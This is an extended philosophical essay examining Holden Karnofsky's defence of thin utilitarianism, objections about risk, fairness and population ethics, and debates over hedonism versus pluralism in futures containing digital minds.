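In *Defending One-Dimensional Ethics*, Karnofsky presents the argument as a dialogue between a utilitarian and a non-utilitarian version of himself. The utilitarian describes three buttons. The first gives one person a relaxing day at the beach, the second gives someone else a few hours there, and the third spares that second person a 1 in 100 million chance of dying in their prime.

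The non-utilitarian wants to prevent the death. But driving about two and a half miles carries the same risk, and people happily drive further to reach a beach. So the second person is better off with the few hours than with the added safety, and better off still with the full day. The utilitarian then replaces the full day with a 1 in 100 million chance of giving 100 million people a day each. Cancelling the probabilities, as in the hen example, shows that 100 million days at the beach outweigh one early death.

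This conclusion is less shocking than it sounds, since 100 million days is about 274,000 years. But the utilitarian goes much further, claiming that enough single minutes of pleasure could outweigh a person being tortured to death, because people already accept tiny risks of such a death for small conveniences. One reader rejected this step because they thought terrible experiences are bad in a way that missing out on pleasant ones is not. If they had only themselves to consider, they thought, perhaps they shouldn't take even a tiny risk of a terrible experience. They would still leave the house, because other people would suffer more if they stayed in and did nothing to help.

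The second half of the dialogue concerns a donor with $1 billion. Suppose $2,000 spent on bednets prevents one child's death from malaria, and $15,000 gives one disadvantaged American student a much better education. If these figures hold however much the donor spends, the money could save 500,000 children or help about 67,000 students. The utilitarian would spend all of it on bednets. Asked whether this concentrates too much money on one cause, he replies that people diversify their own spending because the hundredth banana of the week is worth less to them than the first, whereas here the last $2,000 saves a child just as the first did.

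The non-utilitarian also feels that he owes something to people whom his own society has treated unfairly. The utilitarian answers that this concerns the donor's guilt. He argues that nearly everyone would choose bednets behind the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment introduced by Harsanyi and made famous by John Rawls, in which people choose without knowing who they will turn out to be. This is persuasive if the donor's only aim is to benefit people. But a debt is a particular person's claim on the donor, and he still owes it even if people behind the veil would choose to ignore it.

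### Where the assumptions could fail

One objection to expected utility theory is that some goods might matter so much that no quantity of lesser goods could match them. If so, no number of beach days could equal the value of a life. Kenny Easwaran, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that no solid argument rules out such values, although he doubts that they exist. Karnofsky agreed that there is no conclusive argument, but finds the view unappealing because if avoiding death took absolute priority, nobody could justify driving to the beach.

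Another reader preferred "limited aggregation", under which the number of people affected matters when the harms are similar in size, but nobody should be left being electrocuted so that a huge audience can keep enjoying a show. This fits most people's intuitions better than either extreme, but it usually means that the ranking of two options can change when a third becomes available. Karnofsky does not seem to have replied.

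On risk, the utilitarian in the dialogue calls caution in giving selfish. If a gamble will help either 2N people or nobody, each of the 2N has about the same chance of being helped as under a plan certain to help N of them. Easwaran replied with the work of the philosopher Lara Buchak, who argues that rational people may give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would justify. This would undo the four-person example. Suppose each person starts from the guaranteed $1,000 and multiplies the possible extra $5,000 by the square of its probability. The lottery is then worth

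$1,000 + 0.0625 × $5,000 = $1,312.50,

and everyone prefers the equal split. Easwaran added that such caution makes little difference over many independent decisions, since luck evens out, but that one enormous donation is just the kind of case where it does matter. Karnofsky conceded that he had not dealt with risk aversion fully and had only tried to show why the intuition might mislead.

Fairness raises an objection to a different step. Suppose Alice and Bob would benefit equally from something that only one of them can have. Tossing a coin seems fairer than simply giving it to Alice, but one commenter noted that anyone who weights Alice and Bob equally and accepts Harsanyi's assumptions must consider the two methods equally good. The four-person example depends on the same step when it moves from a lottery that gives everyone a chance to an outcome that simply favours D. Karnofsky did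 not reply to the comment, but his post says that if people mind unfairness, it lowers their utility and is therefore counted in the sum. That covers people who care about fairness for themselves, but not the view that a fair chance matters whether or not they care.

Karnofsky wrote in a footnote that a monster with enough utility, or a legion with enough members, can make the total as large as anyone likes. The philosopher Jacob Nebel thought this required an extra premise, such as that utilities have no upper limit, and nobody answered him. He is right about the monster, since a cap on one being's utility would also cap its share of the total. The claim about the legion is less open to this objection, because the hen argument needs only enough similar individuals who each get a modest benefit. Removing the cap would also create a problem, since, as another commenter observed, people who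 maximise unlimited utilities can themselves accept the sure-loss bets that the theory was meant to prevent.

### Adding people

Karnofsky's third legion, future people, raises another problem because many of them may never exist. The two speakers return to discuss it in *Debating myself on whether "extra lives lived" are as good as "deaths prevented"*. The utilitarian supposes that 10<sup>18</sup> people could live if humanity survives and spreads, and gives this a 1 percent chance. Reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million would then create 100 million lives on average, while a very successful donor today could prevent perhaps 10,000 early deaths.

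The non-utilitarian thinks that creating a happy person benefits nobody, and that adding people with reasonably good lives is neutral. The utilitarian responds by comparing three worlds. World A has 5 billion people whose lives rate 8 out of 10. World B has 5 billion people at 8.1 and another 5 billion at 7. World C has 10 billion people at 8. B seems better than A, and C seems better than B, so C should be better than A. Yet C differs from A only in having twice as many people. The utilitarian adds that if bad lives make the future worse but good lives don't make it better, even a small risk of a dystopia would make extinction desirable.

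The non-utilitarian has a counterexample too. World D contains 10<sup>18</sup> flourishing people. World E contains 10<sup>18</sup> people in horrible suffering and a larger number with mediocre lives that are only just worth living. The utilitarian thinks E is better if it contains enough mediocre lives. If a flourishing life counts as 100, a horrible one as −100 and a mediocre one as 1, E needs more than 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> mediocre lives to be better. The utilitarian accepts this because philosophers have proved that no theory can satisfy all the common intuitions about population. The non-utilitarian feels "tricked" and sees no need to choose a theory.

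Harsanyi's theorem cannot settle this argument because it only compares how well each person in a fixed set does. To apply it to people who may never exist, Karnofsky has to include them in the set and treat existence as a benefit to them, as his derivation openly assumes. The theorem then shows how to add up the benefits, but it gives no reason to think that existence is one.

Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with ranking worlds by either total or average well-being, because the two rankings agree whenever the worlds contain the same number of people. They can disagree when the numbers differ. World B has an average of 7.55, so the average view ranks it below World A and avoids the three-world argument's conclusion. Harsanyi favoured the average view. It has absurd results too, since it implies that a world of people in agony would improve if more people in slightly milder agony joined it,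 but the theorem doesn't rule these results out. The case for creating future people therefore rests on the dialogue's examples. These suggest that extra good lives have some value but, as one reader noticed, not that each is worth as much as a prevented death.

In *Biting the (Philosophical) Bullet* (2022), the animal advocate Matt Ball denies that any number of mediocre lives could make World E better than World D. He argues that only individuals suffer and nobody experiences the total. Karnofsky does not appear to have responded to him directly. A reader of the dialogue made a similar argument, drawing on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who holds that value is always value for someone. On this view, if Jack would enjoy Jill's convertible more than she does, giving it to him is better for Jack and worse for Jill, but there is no further sense in which it is better overall.

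Karnofsky asked this reader whether a sacrifice today to limit climate change would then be neither good nor bad overall. He also asked whom it would benefit, since any such policy affects which people are later born. The reader answered that we have duties to whoever comes to exist, but admitted that this approach handles uncertainty awkwardly. Harsanyi can agree that all value is value for someone, because his sum only ranks choices, and nobody has to experience it. But on Korsgaard's view, no overall ranking exists. This position is coherent, but it makes it hard to say why a donor should save five people rather than one.

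### Promises, donations and maximization

Thin utilitarianism leaves open what well-being is and exactly who counts, and Karnofsky defends it only for some decisions. One source of his reservations is the Pareto principle. Suppose that breaking a promise to B would leave A with a utility of 50 and B with 10, while keeping it would leave them with 10 and 20. Suppose also that they find a useful object, and that they would have 49.9 and 10 if A gets it, or 10.1 and 20 if B does. The principle then commits anyone who thinks A should get the object to approving of breaking the promise, because breaking it is slightly better for A than getting the object, keeping it is slightly worse for A than letting B have the object, and B is equally well off in each comparison. Karnofsky is far more confident that breaking promises is wrong than that it usually has bad consequences, and he would often keep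 a promise even if breaking it seemed certain to harm nobody.

Karnofsky therefore uses utilitarianism for choices that are good but optional, such as where to donate or which career to follow, and not to decide whether to keep promises or be honest. One reader asked why he did not follow the system he had argued for. His best answer is that donors face few competing obligations, as long as they act legally and without coercion or deception. But he does not fully follow the system even when donating. He writes that these arguments alone would move him to spend a chunk of $1 billion on preventing extinction, though probably not most of it.

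Karnofsky gave a broader warning in September 2022, in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*. He argued that maximizing one thing means sacrificing everything else to it, which is dangerous unless people are sure they have chosen the right thing. Effective altruists cannot define or measure the good they want to maximize. Some think a larger future population would be better and others think it would be worse, so a less moderate movement could split into hostile camps. He also worried about the movement's honesty, because even if 80 percent of its utilitarians concluded that their theory favours integrity, the other 20 percent could do great damage. He thought the movement mostly avoided these dangers because its members were reasonable people with mixed values, not because its ideas protected it.

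Arden Koehler, replying to the essay, thought the stronger pressure was towards moderation, since people want to be liked and live normal lives. She also suggested that uncertainty about what is good makes maximizing safer, because it leads people to hedge. That holds only for people who take their uncertainty seriously. Two months later, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in a fraud scandal. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's most prominent donors. Karnofsky wrote afterwards that he would keep most of the essay but make the part about avoiding the dangers less reassuring.

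Karnofsky had promised posts on the main weaknesses of future-proof ethics and on how to combine it with common sense, and further dialogues in which the non-utilitarian would raise stronger objections. None of these seems to have appeared. In the same comment about FTX, he said he had long wanted to write a detailed case against "hard-core utilitarianism" but could not promise to do so soon.

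## Pleasure or many goods in futures shaped by AI

Thin utilitarianism is the view that people should add up benefits, but it doesn't define what a benefit is. Today the definition rarely matters, because preventing malaria helps a child on any theory of what makes a life go well. It would matter a great deal if a civilisation could design minds and run them on computers. On some theories the best future would contain vast numbers of minds in simple bliss, and on others it would contain people with knowledge, friends and ambitions.

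### From a world without cancer to constant bliss

In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky describes a range of worlds, from one barely different from today's to one that has almost nothing in common with it. He doesn't expect any single world to satisfy most readers, but he hopes each reader will find some point on the range that satisfies them.

At the cautious end, the world is the same as today except that cancer does not exist. Readers can extend this by removing whatever else they consider plainly bad, such as hunger, racism and violence (though martial arts could stay, since both fighters agree to them). Hardly anyone would object to the result, but it would not inspire many people.

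At the radical end of Karnofsky's range of utopias, everyone feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time. The pleasure might be a stupor, a calm enlightenment, or one lovely moment that repeats forever while the person forgets each repetition. Karnofsky includes this world to complete the range, not as a proposal. He calls it "off-the-charts dull, homogeneous, and alien", the three faults he finds in descriptions of utopia generally.

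Karnofsky puts two worlds of art, games and science in between. In the more cautious one, nobody has to work for food or medical care, and violence does no permanent damage. A "song" can be fifty years of a simulated twentieth-century life. The listener marries at about 25, goes through a slow and painful divorce at about 50, and then wanders into a bar where a band is playing music that fits the moment perfectly. Players can fight a realistic war in which anyone killed leaves the game. People still compete for audiences, and many of them fail and feel jealous. The more radical version is the same, except that meditation and similar practices have made nearly everyone calmer and more generous. Karnofsky finds it slightly duller and stranger than the more cautious one.

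Karnofsky expects some readers to complain that art and games are not meaningful enough, and that they would rather save lives. He replies that most people today don't save lives for a living, and that those who do seem no happier or more fulfilled. This treats the value of saving lives as depending on how the rescuer feels. But a doctor may care mainly that her patients live, and a better reason for her to accept this world is that nobody in it needs rescuing.

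Karnofsky then combines all four worlds. Each citizen starts in a waiting room with four doors, one to each world, and chooses a door and a rule for reconsidering. One person might remember the room and be able to return at any time by silently reciting a code. Another might forget the room and return to it automatically after ten years. People live long enough to try each world about twice, for 60 or 70 years each time, and anyone can design further worlds, including ones with their own waiting rooms. The arrangement depends heavily on what digital people could do. Karnofsky finds it somewhat plausible and satisfying, which he would not say of any of the four worlds separately.

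The waiting room removes the suspicion that people are forced into a world, but it works best for people who arrive with tastes of their own. Ten years of unbroken bliss might change what a person wants, so choosing to return to it would be weak evidence that bliss was best for them. People also raise families behind some of the doors, and a child born there would reach the waiting room, if at all, with tastes that world had already formed.

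Karnofsky doesn't want anyone to build this or any other utopian design, because he trusts gradual improvement more. If great emotional calm became easy to attain, for example, many people might take it up, others might come to feel that it took away what made life interesting, and some would then decide against it. He considers this process much better than inventing utopias and arguing about them, and thinks that if all goes well it will produce something far better than any utopia readers can now imagine.

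### Varied lives and many goods

The worlds of art and games, and especially the waiting room, support letting people live in different ways. Pluralism about well-being is a separate claim, about what is good for each person. A hedonist can welcome a varied society because different people enjoy different things, so Karnofsky's case for choice doesn't show that hedonism is false. Pluralism also doesn't require people to live differently from one another, since a pluralist can admire a monastery where everyone keeps the same timetable, provided the monks have knowledge, friendship and achievement.

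In *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, Karnofsky says he is "partial to" informed-desire theory and "not a big fan" of hedonism. He doesn't feel strongly about any complete version of utilitarianism, and he points out that the theorem works with any theory of well-being, or with a weighted mixture of several. Hedonism would have made it easier to add up well-being across people, since quantities of pleasure could supply a common unit for comparing them, which expected utility theory doesn't provide.

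Informed-desire theory isn't pluralism either, because it recognises only one good, getting what one would want if one knew enough. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, give the example of someone who wants cherry pie without knowing they are allergic to cherries. Eating it satisfies their actual desire but does them no good. Because well-informed people still want very different things, the theory gives some support to a varied world. It also fits Karnofsky's dislike of paternalism, since he wants to make choices that the people affected would appreciate if they understood the consequences.

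### The case for bliss

Karnofsky warns readers that they can mistake disgust at unfamiliar people for moral disapproval. A hedonist can reply that a world of constant pleasure is unfamiliar too, and ask why anyone should trust disgust at it more than earlier generations' disgust at homosexuality.

The philosopher Neil Sinhababu makes an argument of this kind in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*. He grants that hedonism is counterintuitive but thinks moral intuitions are too unreliable for this to count against it. In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, he points out that societies have disagreed even about genocide, which the Old Testament commands in places. Evolution also shaped people's moral beliefs to help them survive and reproduce, and there is no obvious reason why true moral beliefs would do that better than false ones. He thinks people can still form reliable moral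 beliefs by attending to their own experience. They learn this way that sounds have volume, and he argues that they learn in the same way that pleasure is good. If every other source of moral belief is unreliable, pleasure is probably the only good thing, and the feeling that a world of bliss lacks something is another intuition to discard.

Carlsmith, a philosopher who is not a hedonist, rejects the step about experience. He accepts for the sake of argument that people have unusually direct knowledge of how pleasure feels. But if value is something beyond the natural world, then knowing a feeling, which is part of the natural world, does not reveal its value. If value is instead part of the natural world, a person still has to work out which part the word "good" refers to, and cannot do so by introspection. This objection seems right. Loudness is a feature of how a sound is experienced,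 and Sinhababu needs to show that goodness is a feature of pleasure in the same way. Unless he does, his doubts about moral intuition also apply to the belief that pleasure is good.

Another argument for hedonism does not rely on introspection. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble starts from the principle that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects that being's experience. Many people find this plausible, but it conflicts with informed-desire theory. Anyone who thinks a wife is worse off because of an affair she never discovers must reject the principle.

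The hedonist's best case may be that critics picture the wrong sort of pleasure. Carlsmith, quoting his own earlier writing, denies that the best possible pleasure would resemble "a twitching lab rat on a heroin drip". He imagines it as energetic, boundless and full of laughter and love, and calls casual scorn for it foolish. According to *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom similarly urges readers of his book not to reflexively scorn safe, permanent, artificial bliss. Bostrom has also imagined great apes debating whether to evolve into humans and listing unlimited bananas among the advantages. People who judge bliss by the pleasures they already know may be making the apes' mistake, but so may pluralists who assume that the best future would contain today's friendships and careers with the problems removed.

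### What bliss would leave out

The best-known objection to hedonism is Nozick's experience machine, which gives people whatever experiences they like while cutting them off from the real world. Carlsmith tells a version about Phoebe, a physicist with a loving family who is close to a Nobel Prize-winning theory. She strongly prefers her real life to such a machine and has signed a notarised statement forbidding anyone to put her in one without her consent. Her neighbour Allan becomes convinced that only pleasure and pain matter, so he drugs her, puts her in a machine and leaves an android in her place. She now has more pleasure, but her physics is false and her family members are unconscious simulations.

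Carlsmith's main intuition is that Allan violated Phoebe's will, whether or not her life got worse. The story is therefore good evidence that something besides pleasure matters, but weaker evidence that knowledge and real relationships are good for her in themselves. Someone who entered the machine willingly would have no such complaint.

The objection becomes stronger when people can design the minds that feel the pleasure. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts by observing that increasing pleasure today means improving somebody's life, because only living creatures feel pleasure. Advanced technology could produce pleasure without improving anybody's life. A computer could repeatedly simulate the moment when a man hears his girlfriend accept his proposal, without simulating the relationship that led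 to it. The pleasure that takes the fewest resources to produce might be that of a butterfly sipping nectar.

Even companionship might waste computing power. In an online game, 100 players who stay far apart each need only a connection to the server, but 100 players in one place also have to keep track of one another, which adds 4,950 pairs to track. If simulating people works similarly, a large number of contented people living alone could produce more pleasure than a smaller number of friends using the same computing power.

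Nobody knows which minds would be most efficient, but the argument doesn't depend on the answer. Anyone who would reject the butterflies even if they did maximise pleasure accepts that pleasure is not all that matters. The essay compares pleasure to national income, which people stop wanting to maximise once it no longer correlates with welfare.

One reader, a hedonist, agreed that this was the most compelling criticism they had seen but expected a different outcome. They thought a mind's capacity for good experience probably grows faster than the computing power it uses. If so, the most efficient future would contain large, interconnected minds with rich experiences rather than isolated ones repeating a simple pleasure. They added that they would not impose a future that other people rejected. Their prediction makes the hedonist future more attractive, but it rests on a guess about computing,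 and hedonism would still favour the butterflies if the guess were wrong.

Another reader had learned to reach states of intense physical pleasure through meditation. After about ten minutes they became bored, though the pleasure was just as strong, and wanted to do something less pleasant. This is one person's report, but this person had experienced a little of the bliss, so their reaction is harder to dismiss as disgust at the unfamiliar. A hedonist could propose removing the boredom too. That would change the person's wants to suit the pleasure, and a pluralist would count the lost interest in other things as part of the harm.

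### Cheap minds in vast numbers

Karnofsky doesn't discuss how his two sets of posts bear on each other here, but they are in tension. He dislikes homogeneous worlds, yet aggregation favors giving a small benefit to an enormous number of similar beings when doing so takes few resources. He even says he likes the term "utility legion" partly because it suggests homogeneity and discipline.

Suppose a certain amount of computing power can run either a million digital people with rich lives, each worth 100 units of well-being, or a billion simple minds, each worth 1. The rich lives total 100 million units and the simple minds total 1 billion. Since the billionth simple mind counts as much as the first, moving computing power from rich lives to simple minds always raises the total, which is highest when no rich lives remain.

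In *No Easy Eutopia*, which the research group Forethought published in August 2025, the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider views on which each parcel of resources adds separately to the value of the world. On such a view, the best future repeats, as often as possible, the arrangement that yields the most value for the resources used. That arrangement might be a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube, but it might also be a planet with a long history. Such a view could therefore favour many copies of one diverse planet, which would not seem homogeneous to anyone living there.

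Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe views that multiply different goods instead of adding up parcels. Suppose a future's value is the product of its scores, each between 0 and 1, on five independent goods. A future with perfect scores on four and 0.1 on diversity is then worth only 0.1. Such a view would rule out the billion simple minds, but Karnofsky can't easily adopt it, because the assumptions behind Harsanyi's theorem imply that only individuals' welfare matters. Under those assumptions, diversity counts only if it makes somebody better off.

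His preference for informed desire gives some protection. On this theory, pleasure would benefit a butterfly only if the butterfly would want it, and a digital person who wanted friends would be badly off alone. But engineers could also design the wants. Suppose a mind wants only to look at a blue wall, and is looking at one. Its desire doesn't rest on any mistake, so learning about music or friendship would not change what it wants, and it already has everything it would want if fully informed.

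Such wants may not be difficult to design. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe AI agents, built around a language model, that live in a simulated town. One agent planned a Valentine's Day party and invited the other residents because its initial description gave it that goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that agents like this have desires on most theories of desire, and that they may have well-being even without being conscious. Under sentientism, the agent would matter morally only if it could feel pleasure or suffering, and a blue-wall mind that had feelings would matter too.

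Karnofsky could deny that creating a desire in order to satisfy it does any good. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention a supporting case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. He imagines a harmless drug that causes neither pleasure nor pain but makes anyone who starts taking it want another injection every morning. With a reliable supply, that person would have many more satisfied desires, yet the drug hardly seems to improve their life. If the same is true of newly created minds, creating the blue-wall minds does no good. But future people will also have new desires that their lives will satisfy, so Karnofsky would have to explain why creating these people is a benefit when creating the blue-wall minds is not.

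In *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, Karnofsky notes that whether a five-year-old stays in their home country or moves abroad, they may grow up to find the other option unacceptable, so their later desires can't settle which choice was better. A mind that nobody has built yet doesn't even have present desires to consult, as the child does.

Another defence is to adjust the weights. Expected utility theory doesn't determine how a blue-wall mind's complete satisfaction compares with a human being's mixed success, and Karnofsky accepts weights that simply seem fair. In the example above, valuing each simple mind at less than 0.1 instead of 1 would reverse the result. But if engineers could make each simple mind with a hundredth of the resources, the weight would have to fall a hundredfold too. If he kept lowering it to get the answer he wanted, the conclusion would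 come entirely from his judgement that the rich lives were better.

Karnofsky's limits on utilitarianism do more to protect variety, though not completely. He thinks government policy should be fair, predictable and workable, and should help society function better, so he would not ask a state to fill space with the satisfied minds that need the fewest resources. But he applies utilitarian reasoning to donations, and a rich donor could create billions of blue-wall minds without coercing or deceiving anyone. Karnofsky probably wouldn't do this, because he only partly accepts these arguments. A donor who fully accepted them would, and variety would then depend on other people owning resources and using them differently.

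### Who would do the choosing

That makes Karnofsky's preference for gradual change and individual choice his most important safeguard. It relies on people noticing when a change has made life worse and reversing it. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that future people could engineer themselves and their children to be highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances, in which case nobody would complain. They also suggest that if digital minds had votes and multiplied quickly, those minds would soon be the majority. Whoever designed them would greatly influence what later generations chose.

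People who use AI systems face a milder version of this problem. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, argue that developers should build AI that actively helps people flourish as well as avoiding harm. They reject treating well-being as a single quantity to maximise, and want users and communities to decide what a system should help them pursue. A user might, for example, authorise an assistant to hold them to their long-term goals. This emphasis on choice resembles Karnofsky's. But they also warn that social surroundings and technology keep reshaping people's preferences, so a system that simply gives people what they ask for may serve them badly. Favouring long-term goals over impulses makes sense for people who already have such goals, but it doesn't help a developer decide what a new mind should want.

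Gradual change might also stop well short of the best outcome. Forethought's essay describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, with little suffering among animals or digital beings. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even this could have less than half the value of the best future humanity could realistically reach, for example if people settled on the wrong theory of well-being. The common-sense utopia might have too little bliss if hedonism is true, while a world of pure bliss would lack almost everything of value if pluralism is true. Karnofsky can accept this, because he claims only that the future could be far better than the present.

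A narrow target can still be a likely outcome if people aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of aeroplanes, which are common because engineers set out to build them, even though very few ways of shaping metal produce one. People would similarly have to aim for a near-best future, but Karnofsky's gradualism gives them no such definite target. MacAskill's compromise, described in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, is to work towards "viatopia", a temporary state in which society can guide itself to a near-best future without having chosen one in advance. Such a society would need early rules about who may create new minds and what those minds may be made to want, since these minds could soon outnumber everyone else taking part in the decision.
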